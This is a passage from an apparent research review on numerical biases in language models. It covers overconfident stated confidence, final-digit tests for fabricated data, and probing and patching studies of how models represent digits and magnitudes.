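Other studies found overconfidence too large for rounding to explain. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that answered 16 to 29 per cent of ten-option questions correctly stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small models stated confidence of 95 per cent or more on over 87 per cent of questions. Asking for a number may increase overconfidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), when a model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14 per cent of the time in words and 80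 per cent of the time on a numerical scale, where 5 meant certain.

Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text. As evidence, they show that the probability two open models assigned to multiples of 5 correlated with how often the models wrote them, at 0.91 and 0.93. This correlation is nearly automatic because both models always wrote their most likely token. Testing the explanation would require counting the numbers in the training text, especially those that express confidence.

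### The final digits of invented data

In measurements with many digits, the last digit is often close to random, so an uneven distribution of last digits can be a sign of fabrication. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013) applied this test to cell counts from a biology laboratory. The counts ran into the thousands, and nobody could control a sample's size down to the last cell, so each final digit should have appeared about a tenth of the time. One investigator's final digits were far more uneven than chance would produce, while the other investigators' passed the test.

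The same test could show whether a language model makes up data the way it states confidence or the way it chooses random numbers. In an invented column of patients' weights, too many values would end in 0 or 5 in the first case, and too few would end in 0 in the second. The blog post on ChatGPT's made-up clinical trial, described earlier, covered too few variables to settle this.

Genuine records will also fail the test if a clinic's staff round weights to the nearest 5 kilograms, so invented data need to be compared with real data recorded in the same way. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that older forensic checks, including those on digits, were not designed for papers written entirely by a model, including the tables.

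### Why one fixed bias per digit is not enough

Models' digit biases appear to depend on the task. Ansari's tuned models avoided round numbers when choosing at random, while GPT-5.2 wrote multiples of 5 at about 4.5 times their share of the scale when stating its confidence. A fixed bias towards or against 0 would have made round numbers either more common in both tasks or less common in both. Similarly, models write too many 1s in wrong arithmetic answers, but their most common grades and confidence figures often begin with 8 or 9.

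A small constant bias could still exist alongside preferences that depend on the task. It could decide the result of a calculation when two answers are almost equally likely, but be far too weak to stop a model from giving 95 per cent as its confidence.

The comparison is also limited because the studies used different models. Ansari's models had at most 8 billion parameters, while the ones Dai and Wang tested on the unusual scales were all much larger. Asking the same model for a random number, a grade and a confidence figure, all from 0 to 100, would show whether its bias toward round numbers reverses with the task.

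## How numbers are represented inside the model

Researchers need to know how a model's hidden activations represent numbers before they can tell whether a wrong digit comes from a failed calculation or an output bias. Based mostly on evidence from probes, they have described digits as points on circles, whole numbers as combinations of waves, and sizes as positions on a compressed scale.

### How a probe works

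A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a quantity, such as a digit, from the hidden activations of a larger model, which stays unchanged. For example, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave 800 additions, such as "327+471=", to the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They stored the residual stream at the equals sign after each of the model's 26 layers and labelled each vector with the first digit of the model's answer. They then trained separate probes for each layer on 70 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest, so the results show at what depth the digit becomes readable.

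Sun and colleagues compared four kinds of probe. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations and rounds it to a digit. A circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle into a digit. A logistic probe computes ten sums, one per digit, and picks the largest. The fourth probe is a small neural network. The linear probe did poorly at every layer, while the other three reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last few layers.

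The linear probe may have failed even though the model represented the digit. If the ten digits lie on a circle, a single weighted sum of the model's activations rises along one side and falls along the other, so it can't put them in order.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found a similar gap for long numbers, which Llama models split into chunks. A probe built from sine waves identified a number's second-to-last chunk from the vector at its last chunk 99 per cent of the time. The tuned lens, a general method for translating hidden activations into tokens, did so about 50 per cent of the time.

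### What a high score can hide

A linear probe can score well by memorising when it has many more weights than numbers to fit. It has one weight for each activation, and the vectors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 activations. With only 26 numbers to fit, such a probe can match almost any labels, including random ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a perfect fit at every layer in this situation, so it does not use the fit to choose between layers.

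A *control task* checks for memorisation. Researchers give each number an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since no rule connects the numbers to their labels, a high score shows that the probe can memorise. Researchers can also test the probe on numbers left out of its training. A probe trained without 17 can predict its last digit only if the vector for 17 has something in common with those for 7, 27 and 37.

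A powerful probe might also do the task itself. Sun and colleagues trained probes that predicted the correct sum even on questions the model got wrong (see the next section). But the activations also contain the two numbers being added, so the probes could have learned to add them. To check, the group trained neural-network probes at layer 5, which read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Yet probes could not predict the sum accurately until much deeper layers, so they were probably not doing the whole addition, although they may have completed a partial result that the model had already computed.

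A probe may also detect a surface feature of the prompt. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of human-like reasoning biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each question had two versions, and in their first experiment only the neutral version told the model to think carefully or avoid bias. Probes distinguished the versions with over 99 per cent accuracy on average. For one family of biases in Llama, accuracy was already 100 per cent at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing. Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes had detected the added instruction.

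Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent, which ruled out chance as the explanation for the original probes' accuracy but did not show what those probes had detected. In a second experiment, both versions contained similar instructions, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. Average accuracy was still 97.8 per cent, but these probes may also have detected the wording, since the two instructions use different words.

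A high score at layer 0 is less suspicious when the label is a property of the token. If 17 is a single token, its starting vector can already contain its last digit. In a digit-by-digit model, the last token of 375 is the 5, so reading the units digit there is trivial. Reading the 3 and the 7 at the same position is more informative, because attention must have moved that information from earlier tokens.

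Even a sound probe shows only that the activations contain information, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers must change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum is 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. A model that stored the sum as a single quantity with a little noise would mostly produce near misses, so Levy and Geva looked for a separate representation of each digit.

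Their probes place a digit t, written in base b, at this point on a circle:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

Researchers trained one probe for each digit place on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on another 200. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Among the other bases, which served as a baseline, base 5 did fairly well, but most of the rest stayed below 20 per cent.

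To test whether Llama used these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped the sign of both coordinates of one digit at layer 3. This moves the point halfway around the circle, which should change the digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit place, and came close in about half. A random number would match 0.1 per cent of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model may also store the number in another form, or may have moved some of the information elsewhere before layer 3.

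### Reading 17 from its angles

On a circle with a period of 10, consecutive whole numbers are 36 degrees apart, so 17 lies at 17 × 36 = 612 degrees, or 252 degrees after subtracting a full turn. On a circle with a period of 100, they are 3.6 degrees apart, so 17 lies at 61.2 degrees. The table also includes periods of 2 and 5, which appear in later studies.

| Period | Angle of 17 | Coordinates | Other numbers at the same point |
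|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | (−1, 0) | All other odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 27, 37 and so on |
| 100 | 61.2° | (0.48, 0.88) | 117, 217 and so on |

Suppose a probe for the last digit computes its two weighted sums for 17 and gets −0.28 and −0.90. These differ slightly from the ideal coordinates, but they give an angle of about 253 degrees. Dividing the angle by 36 gives 7.02, which rounds to 7.

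The longer period gives a number's rough position, and the shorter one gives its last digit precisely. An error of 10 degrees on the period-10 circle leaves the digit unchanged, because the nearest digits are 36 degrees away. The same error on the period-100 circle could turn 17 into 19.8. Combining the two readings still recovers 17, since it is the closest number to 19.8 that ends in 7.

Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit has only ten positions, so every number from 10 to 19 lies at 36 degrees. On a circle with a period of 100, the same numbers spread out between 36 and 68.4 degrees.

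### Numbers as combinations of waves

A Fourier transform can also reveal such patterns. It measures how strongly the values in the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on, taken in order, repeat at each possible period. According to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the starting vectors, or *embeddings*, of numbers in many language models have strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10.

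Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined these waves with a straight line. They modelled the vector for a number a as a mixture of nine functions:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A single circle combined with a line makes a helix, or corkscrew shape. The full pattern has several circles, so "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls it a generalised helix. The paper tested this pattern in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, using activation patching. For a sum such as 17 + 25, the experiment stored the model's vector for 17, then ran a sum with a different first number, patched in the helix version of 17, and measured how much the logit of 42 rose.

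In GPT-J, patching in the real vector raised the correct answer's logit by an average of 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in the helix version raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a summary using the directions along which the vectors vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result, which depends on the numbers' actual order.

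Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 17 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of the sum, 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads in GPT-J's middle layers move the two numbers to the last token, MLP layers combine them, and later MLP layers turn the result into logits.

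The helix does not fully explain how GPT-J represents numbers. It did worse than the summary of main directions on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving equations such as x − a = 0. GPT-J also seems to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones.

### The same pattern in different models

Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The models use different coordinates, so they compared the distances between numbers instead of the vectors. Numbers were arranged more similarly across models than a random sample of tokens was, although the Phi models matched the others less closely. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The group chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, but such a complete overlap among hundreds of possible frequencies would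 not happen by chance.

The pattern also persists from layer to layer. In six models, probes built from sine waves identified numbers absent from training with over 90 per cent accuracy in most cases. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. The residual stream helps explain this because it carries the earlier vector forward.

Probes transferred less well between kinds of text. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences, while probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. A bias study that trains its probes on sums may therefore get unreliable results when it applies them to requests for random numbers.

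Fu and colleagues showed that a model can have a wave pattern in its number vectors without having a usable code for digits. A peak at a period of 10 means that numbers with different last digits have different *average* vectors. If the vectors for numbers with the same last digit vary much more than these averages do, the groups overlap and a probe cannot separate them.

Researchers trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same text, and scored linear probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the last digit, a transformer, the design behind most current language models, scored 85. An LSTM, an older design, scored near 0 despite having a stronger peak at a period of 10. Even a list of how often each number appears in the text had the peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours. When the researchers replaced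 each number in the training text with a random draw that kept these frequencies, the transformer's peaks remained but its probe score fell to chance.

The 63 shared frequencies that Štefánik and colleagues found may partly reflect similarities in how often numbers appear in the models' training text. Their probes are stronger evidence because they worked on numbers outside the probes' training data. Fu and colleagues also found nearly perfect probe scores for the last digit in existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, a much wider range than most studies of number biases inside models cover.

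Models that encode numbers in similar ways can still favour different numbers. In Ansari's tests of random choices from 1 to 30, the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B favoured 14 and 17 respectively. Something other than the broad structure of the code must explain the difference.

The codes may also help explain the apparent preference for primes, which Ansari could not distinguish from an avoidance of multiples of 3. In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, probes could barely recover a number's remainder after division by 3 from its embedding. If larger models are similar, they could avoid multiples of 3 only if later layers computed divisibility by 3 or training lowered the probability of each multiple separately.

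### Compressed magnitude

Psychologists have long suspected that people place numbers on a logarithmic mental scale, where 1 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 100. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for a similar scale in six models. They took numbers near successive powers of ten, found the single direction along which their vectors varied most, and measured how quickly the steps along it grew. The resulting index would be 10 on a linear scale, where each step is ten times the previous one, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all steps are equal. A value below 1 means even stronger compression.

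As a control, the group repeated the test with random letter strings that had the same number of tokens as the numbers. In the table, an order score of 1 means that positions along the direction match the true order exactly.

| Model | Index, numbers | Order score, numbers | Index, letters | Order score, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
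| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

All six indices for numbers are far below 10, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly kept the numbers in order. In Pythia, letter strings gave almost the same result as numbers, so the apparent scale may largely reflect string length. A number's length in digits grows with its logarithm, so the two are easy to confuse.

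Cacioli tested 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the upper half of both models' layers, the distance between two numbers' vectors followed the difference between their logarithms more closely than the difference between the numbers themselves. At Llama's best-fitting layers, a logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, while a linear scale explained 14 to 32 per cent. The size of the numbers accounted for much more of the pattern than their digit count did.

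Cacioli suggests that training text produces this compression. Research on perception predicts that a system with limited capacity does best if it devotes more of that capacity to common values, and small numbers are more common than large ones. In six million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n to the power −0.77, and first-digit frequencies were within one or two percentage points of Benford's law. The match between text and compression is a correlation, as is the match between Shao and colleagues' corpus and the surplus of small digits.

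The models did not clearly use the logarithmic scale in later layers, where it was strongest. Cacioli shifted the activations along the direction for magnitude while the models compared two quantities. In early layers, this had 4.1 times the effect of shifting them along random directions. In later layers, it had only 1.2 times the effect.

### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "linear". *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) uses it to describe probes that compute a weighted sum of the activations, but those probes predict the logarithm of each number. The probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also predict the logarithm. A good fit from such a probe supports a logarithmic scale, because equal steps along its direction correspond to equal ratios between numbers.

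The studies also got different results when they used probes to recover a whole number, but their probes worked differently. Levy and Geva's probe treated the number as one position on a circle of 2,000 and succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even slight noise can change the answer. Štefánik and colleagues usually succeeded, using probes that combine many periods, much as the earlier example combined two to recover 17. Their success is compatible with a separate code for each digit.

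A single vector can contain both digit circles and compressed magnitude, in different parts. Cacioli found that magnitude dominates, but the choice of test numbers made the effect of the last digit hard to see. Of the 17 test numbers that were 10 or larger, 16 end in 0 and so share one point on the period-10 circle; the only exception is the number 15. The circles might account for more of the representation in a sample with varied last digits.

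In GPT-J, the numbers from 0 to 99 are almost evenly spaced along the main direction that represents them. This conflicts with Cacioli's evidence for a logarithmic scale, which would put 10 halfway between 1 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the spacing just after GPT-J's first layer, while Cacioli's results come from the upper layers of other models. The scale may become compressed with depth, or the models may differ. Measuring the same numbers at every layer of one model would help decide between these explanations.

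### Could compression alone produce too many small digits?

Noise in a circular representation of digits would not favour small digits. An 8 would become a 7 or a 9, and a 9 would become an 8 or a 0. If every digit is equally common and errors go equally often in both directions, errors produce each digit as often as they replace it.

Noise on a logarithmic scale affects first digits unevenly, because numbers beginning with 1 take up about six times as much of the scale as numbers beginning with 8. If a model chooses the first digit of an answer from a noisy estimate of the answer's size, overestimating 872 by 15 per cent gives a number just over 1,000, which begins with 1. An estimate of 172 would have to fall by almost half before it began with 8.

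More generally, suppose that equal numbers of correct answers begin with 1 and with 8, that each group is spread evenly over its part of the logarithmic scale, and that errors go up and down equally often. A 1 then replaces an 8 about six times as often as the reverse. The model would write too many leading 1s even without an output bias, meaning a push towards 1 regardless of the evidence. Comparing how often each digit replaces the other, as suggested earlier for arithmetic errors, therefore could not rule out the logarithmic scale as the explanation for the extra leading 1s.

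This explanation works much less well for later digits. Numbers from 810 to 819 take up almost as much of the scale as numbers from 880 to 889, so a noisy estimate of size would hardly favour a 1 over an 8 in the second place. Yet the copying errors that Shao and colleagues describe, such as 14110 for 14100, put an extra 1 after the first digit. The addition errors that Levy and Geva found do not look like noisy estimates of size either, since most left the other digits correct.

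Compression might partly explain why, in the last-term test, Llama 3.1 8B identified the final number in a list more often when that number began with a small digit. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 2 are about six times as far apart as 8 and 9, so small values may be easier to tell apart. That would make the model more accurate on small digits but would not make it write them in place of large ones.

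Compression does not explain which numbers models favour when asked for a random one. If a model picked points evenly along a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, half its answers would be below 10, and its most common answer would be 1, which tuned models almost never choose.

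## Telling an encoded number from a biased output

When a model writes 172 instead of 872, the vectors inside it may still contain the 8. A simple formula shows how that could happen. It is an illustration, not a description of any real model:

logit of digit d = evidence for d from the input + offset of d

The evidence changes from question to question, but the offset stays the same, so it is the simplest form of output bias. As with logits, only the differences between offsets matter.

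Suppose the correct digit is 8 and its only competitor is 1. The input favours 8 by 0.5 nat, but 1 has an offset of 0.8 nat. The digit 1 is then ahead by 0.3 nat, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 0.57. If the input favours 8 by 4 nats instead, 8 is ahead by 3.2 nats and has a probability of about 0.96.

| Evidence for 8 over 1 (nats) | Probability of 8 without the offset | Probability of 8 with the offset |
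|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The offset lowers the probability of 8 by almost 20 percentage points when the evidence is weak, but by only 2 when it is strong. If the decoder always takes the most likely token, the offset changes the answer only when the evidence favours 8 by less than 0.8 nat. An offset therefore has a noticeable effect mainly when the model is uncertain, and it may rarely affect the answers of a model that calculates well.

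The same offset also prevents some mistakes. If the correct digit is 1 and a faulty calculation favours 8 by 0.5 nat, the offset makes 1 the most likely digit again. A model with an offset towards 1 should therefore make fewer mistakes than usual when the correct digit is 1, as well as writing too many 1s elsewhere.

### Estimating the offset

One way to estimate an offset is to compare questions whose correct digit is 8 with questions whose correct digit is 1. Suppose the evidence favours the correct digit by 4 nats in both groups, but 8 leads 1 by 3.2 nats in the first group and 1 leads 8 by 4.8 nats in the second. The offset is half the difference between the two leads, or 0.8 nat.

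The estimate is correct only if the evidence is equally strong in both groups. If the model represents numbers on a compressed scale, where small values are easier to tell apart, the evidence may be stronger when the answer is 1. That difference would look like an offset even if there were none.

Another way is to remove the evidence and see what the model still prefers. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, did this for colours and other attributes. They gave a model the text "Here is a purple broccoli", stored its vector for "broccoli", and inserted the vector into a second prompt that asked whether the colour of x was green or purple. Models often answered green, the usual colour of broccoli, even when the vector contained the information that this one was purple. To correct for this, the group also ran the second prompt with the plain word "broccoli" in place of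 x, and combined the logits from the two runs:

corrected logit = (1 + α) × logit with the vector − α × logit with the plain word

In the illustrative model, the first logit is evidence plus offset and the second is the offset alone, so the corrected logit is (1 + α) × evidence + offset. The correction therefore amplifies the evidence but leaves the offset unchanged. In the example with 0.5 nat of evidence for 8 and an offset of 0.8 nat for 1, the correct digit, 8, has the higher logit once α is above 0.6.

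Gong and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 33 per cent. But a preference for green is specific to broccoli and would be different for a banana, so, unlike the offset, it is not constant. For digits, researchers could use a sum with its numbers blanked out, although a model's preferences on a blank question may differ from those on a real one.

### Three faults that produce the same wrong digit

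A model that writes 1 instead of 8 may have a faulty *representation*, meaning its vectors never contained the 8. It may instead have a faulty *readout*, meaning its vectors contained the 8 but later layers turned them into the wrong digit on this question. Or it may have a *constant offset* towards 1, whatever the question. The table shows the results to expect from each fault.

| Fault | Probe for the correct digit when the answer is wrong | Which wrong digits appear | Lowering the logit of 1 by a fixed amount |
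|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty representation | Usually fails | Depends on the question | Rarely restores the correct digit |
| Faulty readout | Usually succeeds | Depends on the question or its wording | Helps only where the misreading gives a 1 |
| Constant offset | Usually succeeds | The same digit across questions, mostly when the evidence is weak | Removes the surplus of 1s |

A probe alone cannot distinguish a faulty readout from an offset, because it should find the correct digit in both cases. The pattern of errors is more useful. If a model turns 8 into 3 on some questions and 1 on others, a single offset cannot fully explain the errors. An offset is more likely if the errors favour 1 on every kind of question. But a surplus of leading 1s could also come from a noisy estimate on a compressed scale, so later digits are better evidence.

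More than one fault can occur at once. A weak representation gives the model little evidence, and a small offset then decides the answer.

### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* removes the contribution of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, and measures how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the component's value to 0, while mean ablation replaces that value with its average over many inputs.

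The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters when looking for a constant offset. Suppose a neuron adds between 0.4 and 1.2 nats to the logit of 1, depending on the question, with an average of 0.8. Zero ablation removes this contribution entirely. Mean ablation makes the neuron add 0.8 nats on every question, which removes the variation that carried information but keeps the offset. If the surplus of 1s disappears under zero ablation but survives mean ablation, the offset is the likely cause.

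Zero ablation can cause errors that have nothing to do with a neuron's usual role. If the neuron's value is normally far from 0, setting it to 0 may send later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. The contributions also don't add up exactly in a real model, because the model rescales the final vector before computing the logits.

*Activation patching* replaces a value from one run with the value from another run. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used it to study how models count letters. One of their pairs of prompts asks for the number of a's in "apple", which is 1, and the number of p's in "apple", which is 2. The procedure has three steps:

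1. Run the first prompt, store the model's internal values, and record how far the logit of the correct answer, 1, is ahead of the average for its two strongest rivals.
2. Run the second prompt and record the same lead for 1, which is now the wrong answer.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the value at one layer and one token with the stored one, and record the lead once more.

The effect of the replacement is

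share restored = (patched lead − second lead) / (first lead − second lead)

If the lead is 2 nats on the first prompt, −1 on the second and 0.5 after patching, the patched value restored half of the difference. A share near 0 means the value had little effect, and a negative share means patching it in made the first prompt's answer less likely.

Patching between two questions shows where the model carries the information that differs between them, but it cannot find an offset that is the same in both. If a neuron adds 0.8 nat to the logit of the token "1" in both runs, patching replaces 0.8 with 0.8 and nothing changes. A study that relied on patching alone could trace the whole calculation correctly and still miss the bias.

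### What probes find when the answer is wrong

According to earlier research summarized in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), information about numbers can be read from models' hidden states and sometimes affects what the models do. The most direct evidence on wrong answers comes from the addition experiments by Sun and colleagues, whose probes the previous section described.

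The tuned version of Gemma 2 2B got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums of three-digit numbers wrong, about 1 per cent, and all but one of those answers had the wrong first digit. Because errors were so rare, Sun and colleagues chose their sums so that right and wrong answers were about equally common. They trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model wrote and another to predict the correct first digit.

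In the last few layers, the best probes for the correct digit were right more than 90 per cent of the time, about as often as the probes for the model's own digit. This figure includes both the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. If the model got half of them wrong, a probe with 90 per cent accuracy overall must have found the correct digit for at least 80 per cent of that half, even if it made no mistakes on the other half. This is a rough figure because the test set had only 240 questions.

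When the probe for the model's digit and the probe for the correct digit disagree, the model's answer is probably wrong. Sun and colleagues built error detectors in this and similar ways. Most were more than 90 per cent accurate on the balanced set, and some came close to 95 per cent. Detectors trained on plain sums were about 85 per cent accurate on addition steps in word problems, provided the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector was 72 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results were similar for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

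These results suggest that the correct digit isn't missing altogether, but they don't show that the model had a finished answer and failed to write it. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probes learn to refine. A probe trained on questions the model gets wrong can also learn to compensate for the model's usual mistakes. For example, if the model had an offset towards a certain digit, the probe would learn to apply an opposite offset.

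Sun and colleagues had limited success using the detector to fix errors. They asked the model to repeat any step that the detector flagged. Of the 178 flagged steps that were wrong, the model corrected 21 (11.8 per cent) with the best prompts.

The experiment also cannot show whether Gemma has an offset towards 1. Two three-digit numbers add up to at least 200, and Sun and colleagues selected sums for which the model wrote a first digit from 2 to 9.

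The gap between probes and answers is larger when models compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a linear probe picked the larger number more than 90 per cent of the time, while the models' answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for random guessing. Training the models to reduce the probe's error as an additional target improved their answers by 3.22 per cent, but most of the information the probe could read still did not reach the output.

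### Counting letters and answering 1

Letter counting fits the offset model more closely, because some models answer 1 almost regardless of the question. Datta and colleagues gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

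Always answering 1 is a reasonable default for ordinary text, since most letters that occur in a word occur only once. A model that does so counts as biased here because the test makes 2 and 3 just as common.

Probes at the last token of the word identified the correct count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count but suppress it in their last layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, they attribute about 4 per cent of the probability to the second-last MLP layer, 9 per cent to the last layer's attention heads and 8 per cent to its MLP.

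The probe results for Qwen2.5 3B weaken this conclusion. Accuracy fell below 80 per cent at the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the information may never have reached that token.

The other problem is how they measured suppression. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the final output matrix to earlier layers, and tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. They did this only for questions that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end. The gap can also grow when the difference between the two logits stays the same. Suppose the model wrongly answers 1, and the logit for 1 is 0.8 nat above that of the correct digit at every layer. If the two digits together have 1 per cent of the probability at an early layer, the gap is about 0.4 percentage points. If they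 have all of it at the last layer, the gap is about 38 points. Tracking the difference between the logits would show whether the late layers really shifted the model away from the correct count.

Even so, a constant push towards 1 fits Qwen's and Gemma's answers much better than Llama's. Llama is wrong two times in three, but it answers 1, 2 and 3 about equally often, so there is no obvious preference that an offset would explain.

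### When other numbers in the prompt pull the answer

A model's answer can also shift towards a number because that number, or a similar one, appears in the prompt. A different prompt would shift the answer differently, so this is not an offset.

In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) put example questions and answers before the question they wanted the model to answer. For instance, one prompt gave the areas of Anaheim, Gdynia and other places before asking for the area of Sapporo. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 32 billion, using 1,000 questions for each of six properties, such as a person's birth year or a city's population.

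To measure the pull, they used a *partial correlation*, which shows how closely two quantities move together once a third has been accounted for. With ranks in place of raw values, the formula is

r(output, examples | truth) = [r(output, examples) − r(output, truth) × r(examples, truth)] / √[(1 − r(output, truth)²) × (1 − r(examples, truth)²)]

Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.5 with the average of the example answers and at 0.8 with the true answers, and the example averages correlate at 0.4 with the true answers. The partial correlation between the model's answers and the example averages, controlling for the true answers, is about 0.33. The rest of the apparent pull toward the examples arises because both the examples and the model's answers correlate with the true answers.

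In all four models, the partial correlation rose with the number of examples, and the smaller models had higher values. Takagi and colleagues then trained probes to read the requested quantity at the final question mark. With eight examples in the prompt, the probes' readings shifted towards the average of the examples. The models' answers followed these readings, but less closely than the readings followed the examples. This difference was greater in the larger models.

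The result suggests that the examples distort the model's estimate before it writes a digit, and that larger models partly recover from the distortion. But the correlations do not show that the internal shift causes the change in the answer, because the examples could affect each separately. Using patching to change the internal reading while keeping the prompt fixed would test this.

The examples may also be more relevant than they seem. If a model has learned little about Sapporo, the areas of other cities are reasonable evidence of the city's size. Smaller models have probably learned fewer of these facts, so relying on the examples would make more sense for them.

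In their other experiment, Takagi and colleagues trained probes on one property and tested them on another. A probe trained to read the year a person started work predicted birth years better than a probe trained on birth years. The two years are closely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.98 in a larger set of people, so a successful probe may have found a related quantity instead of the intended one. Similarly, a probe for the digit 8 might partly detect that a number is large.

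In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards itself. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) used activation patching to trace anchoring in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors at the tokens of the anchoring hint affected the answer only before the middle layers. The paper concludes from this that the effect is shallow. Attention may instead have copied the information to later tokens by then, in which case the vectors at the original tokens would stop mattering even though the anchor still influenced the answer.

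*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines both model components and the connections between them. It reports that a set of connections reproduces the competition between the correct and anchored answers more faithfully than a set of whole attention heads and MLP layers does. The connections that matter vary between model families, and between base and tuned models.

### The confusion of 9.8 and 9.11

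Some models, when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, answer 9.11. The cause is hard to identify because at least three explanations predict this mistake.

A model that picks 9.11 as larger than 9.8 may be comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, so that 11 counts as larger than 8. It may be treating the numbers as dates, chapter numbers or software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. Or it may have an offset towards tokens that begin with 1. In Llama 3.1, which writes up to three digits in one token, both answers begin with "9" and a point, and the model then chooses between the tokens 8 and 11. This is almost the same choice as in the illustrative model.

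Asking which number is *smaller* would help tell an encoding error from an output bias. A model that encodes 9.11 as larger than 9.8 should wrongly answer 9.8, while an output bias towards the digit 1 would still favour 9.11, the correct answer. A yes-or-no question, such as whether 9.8 is bigger than 9.11, would remove the competition between digits.

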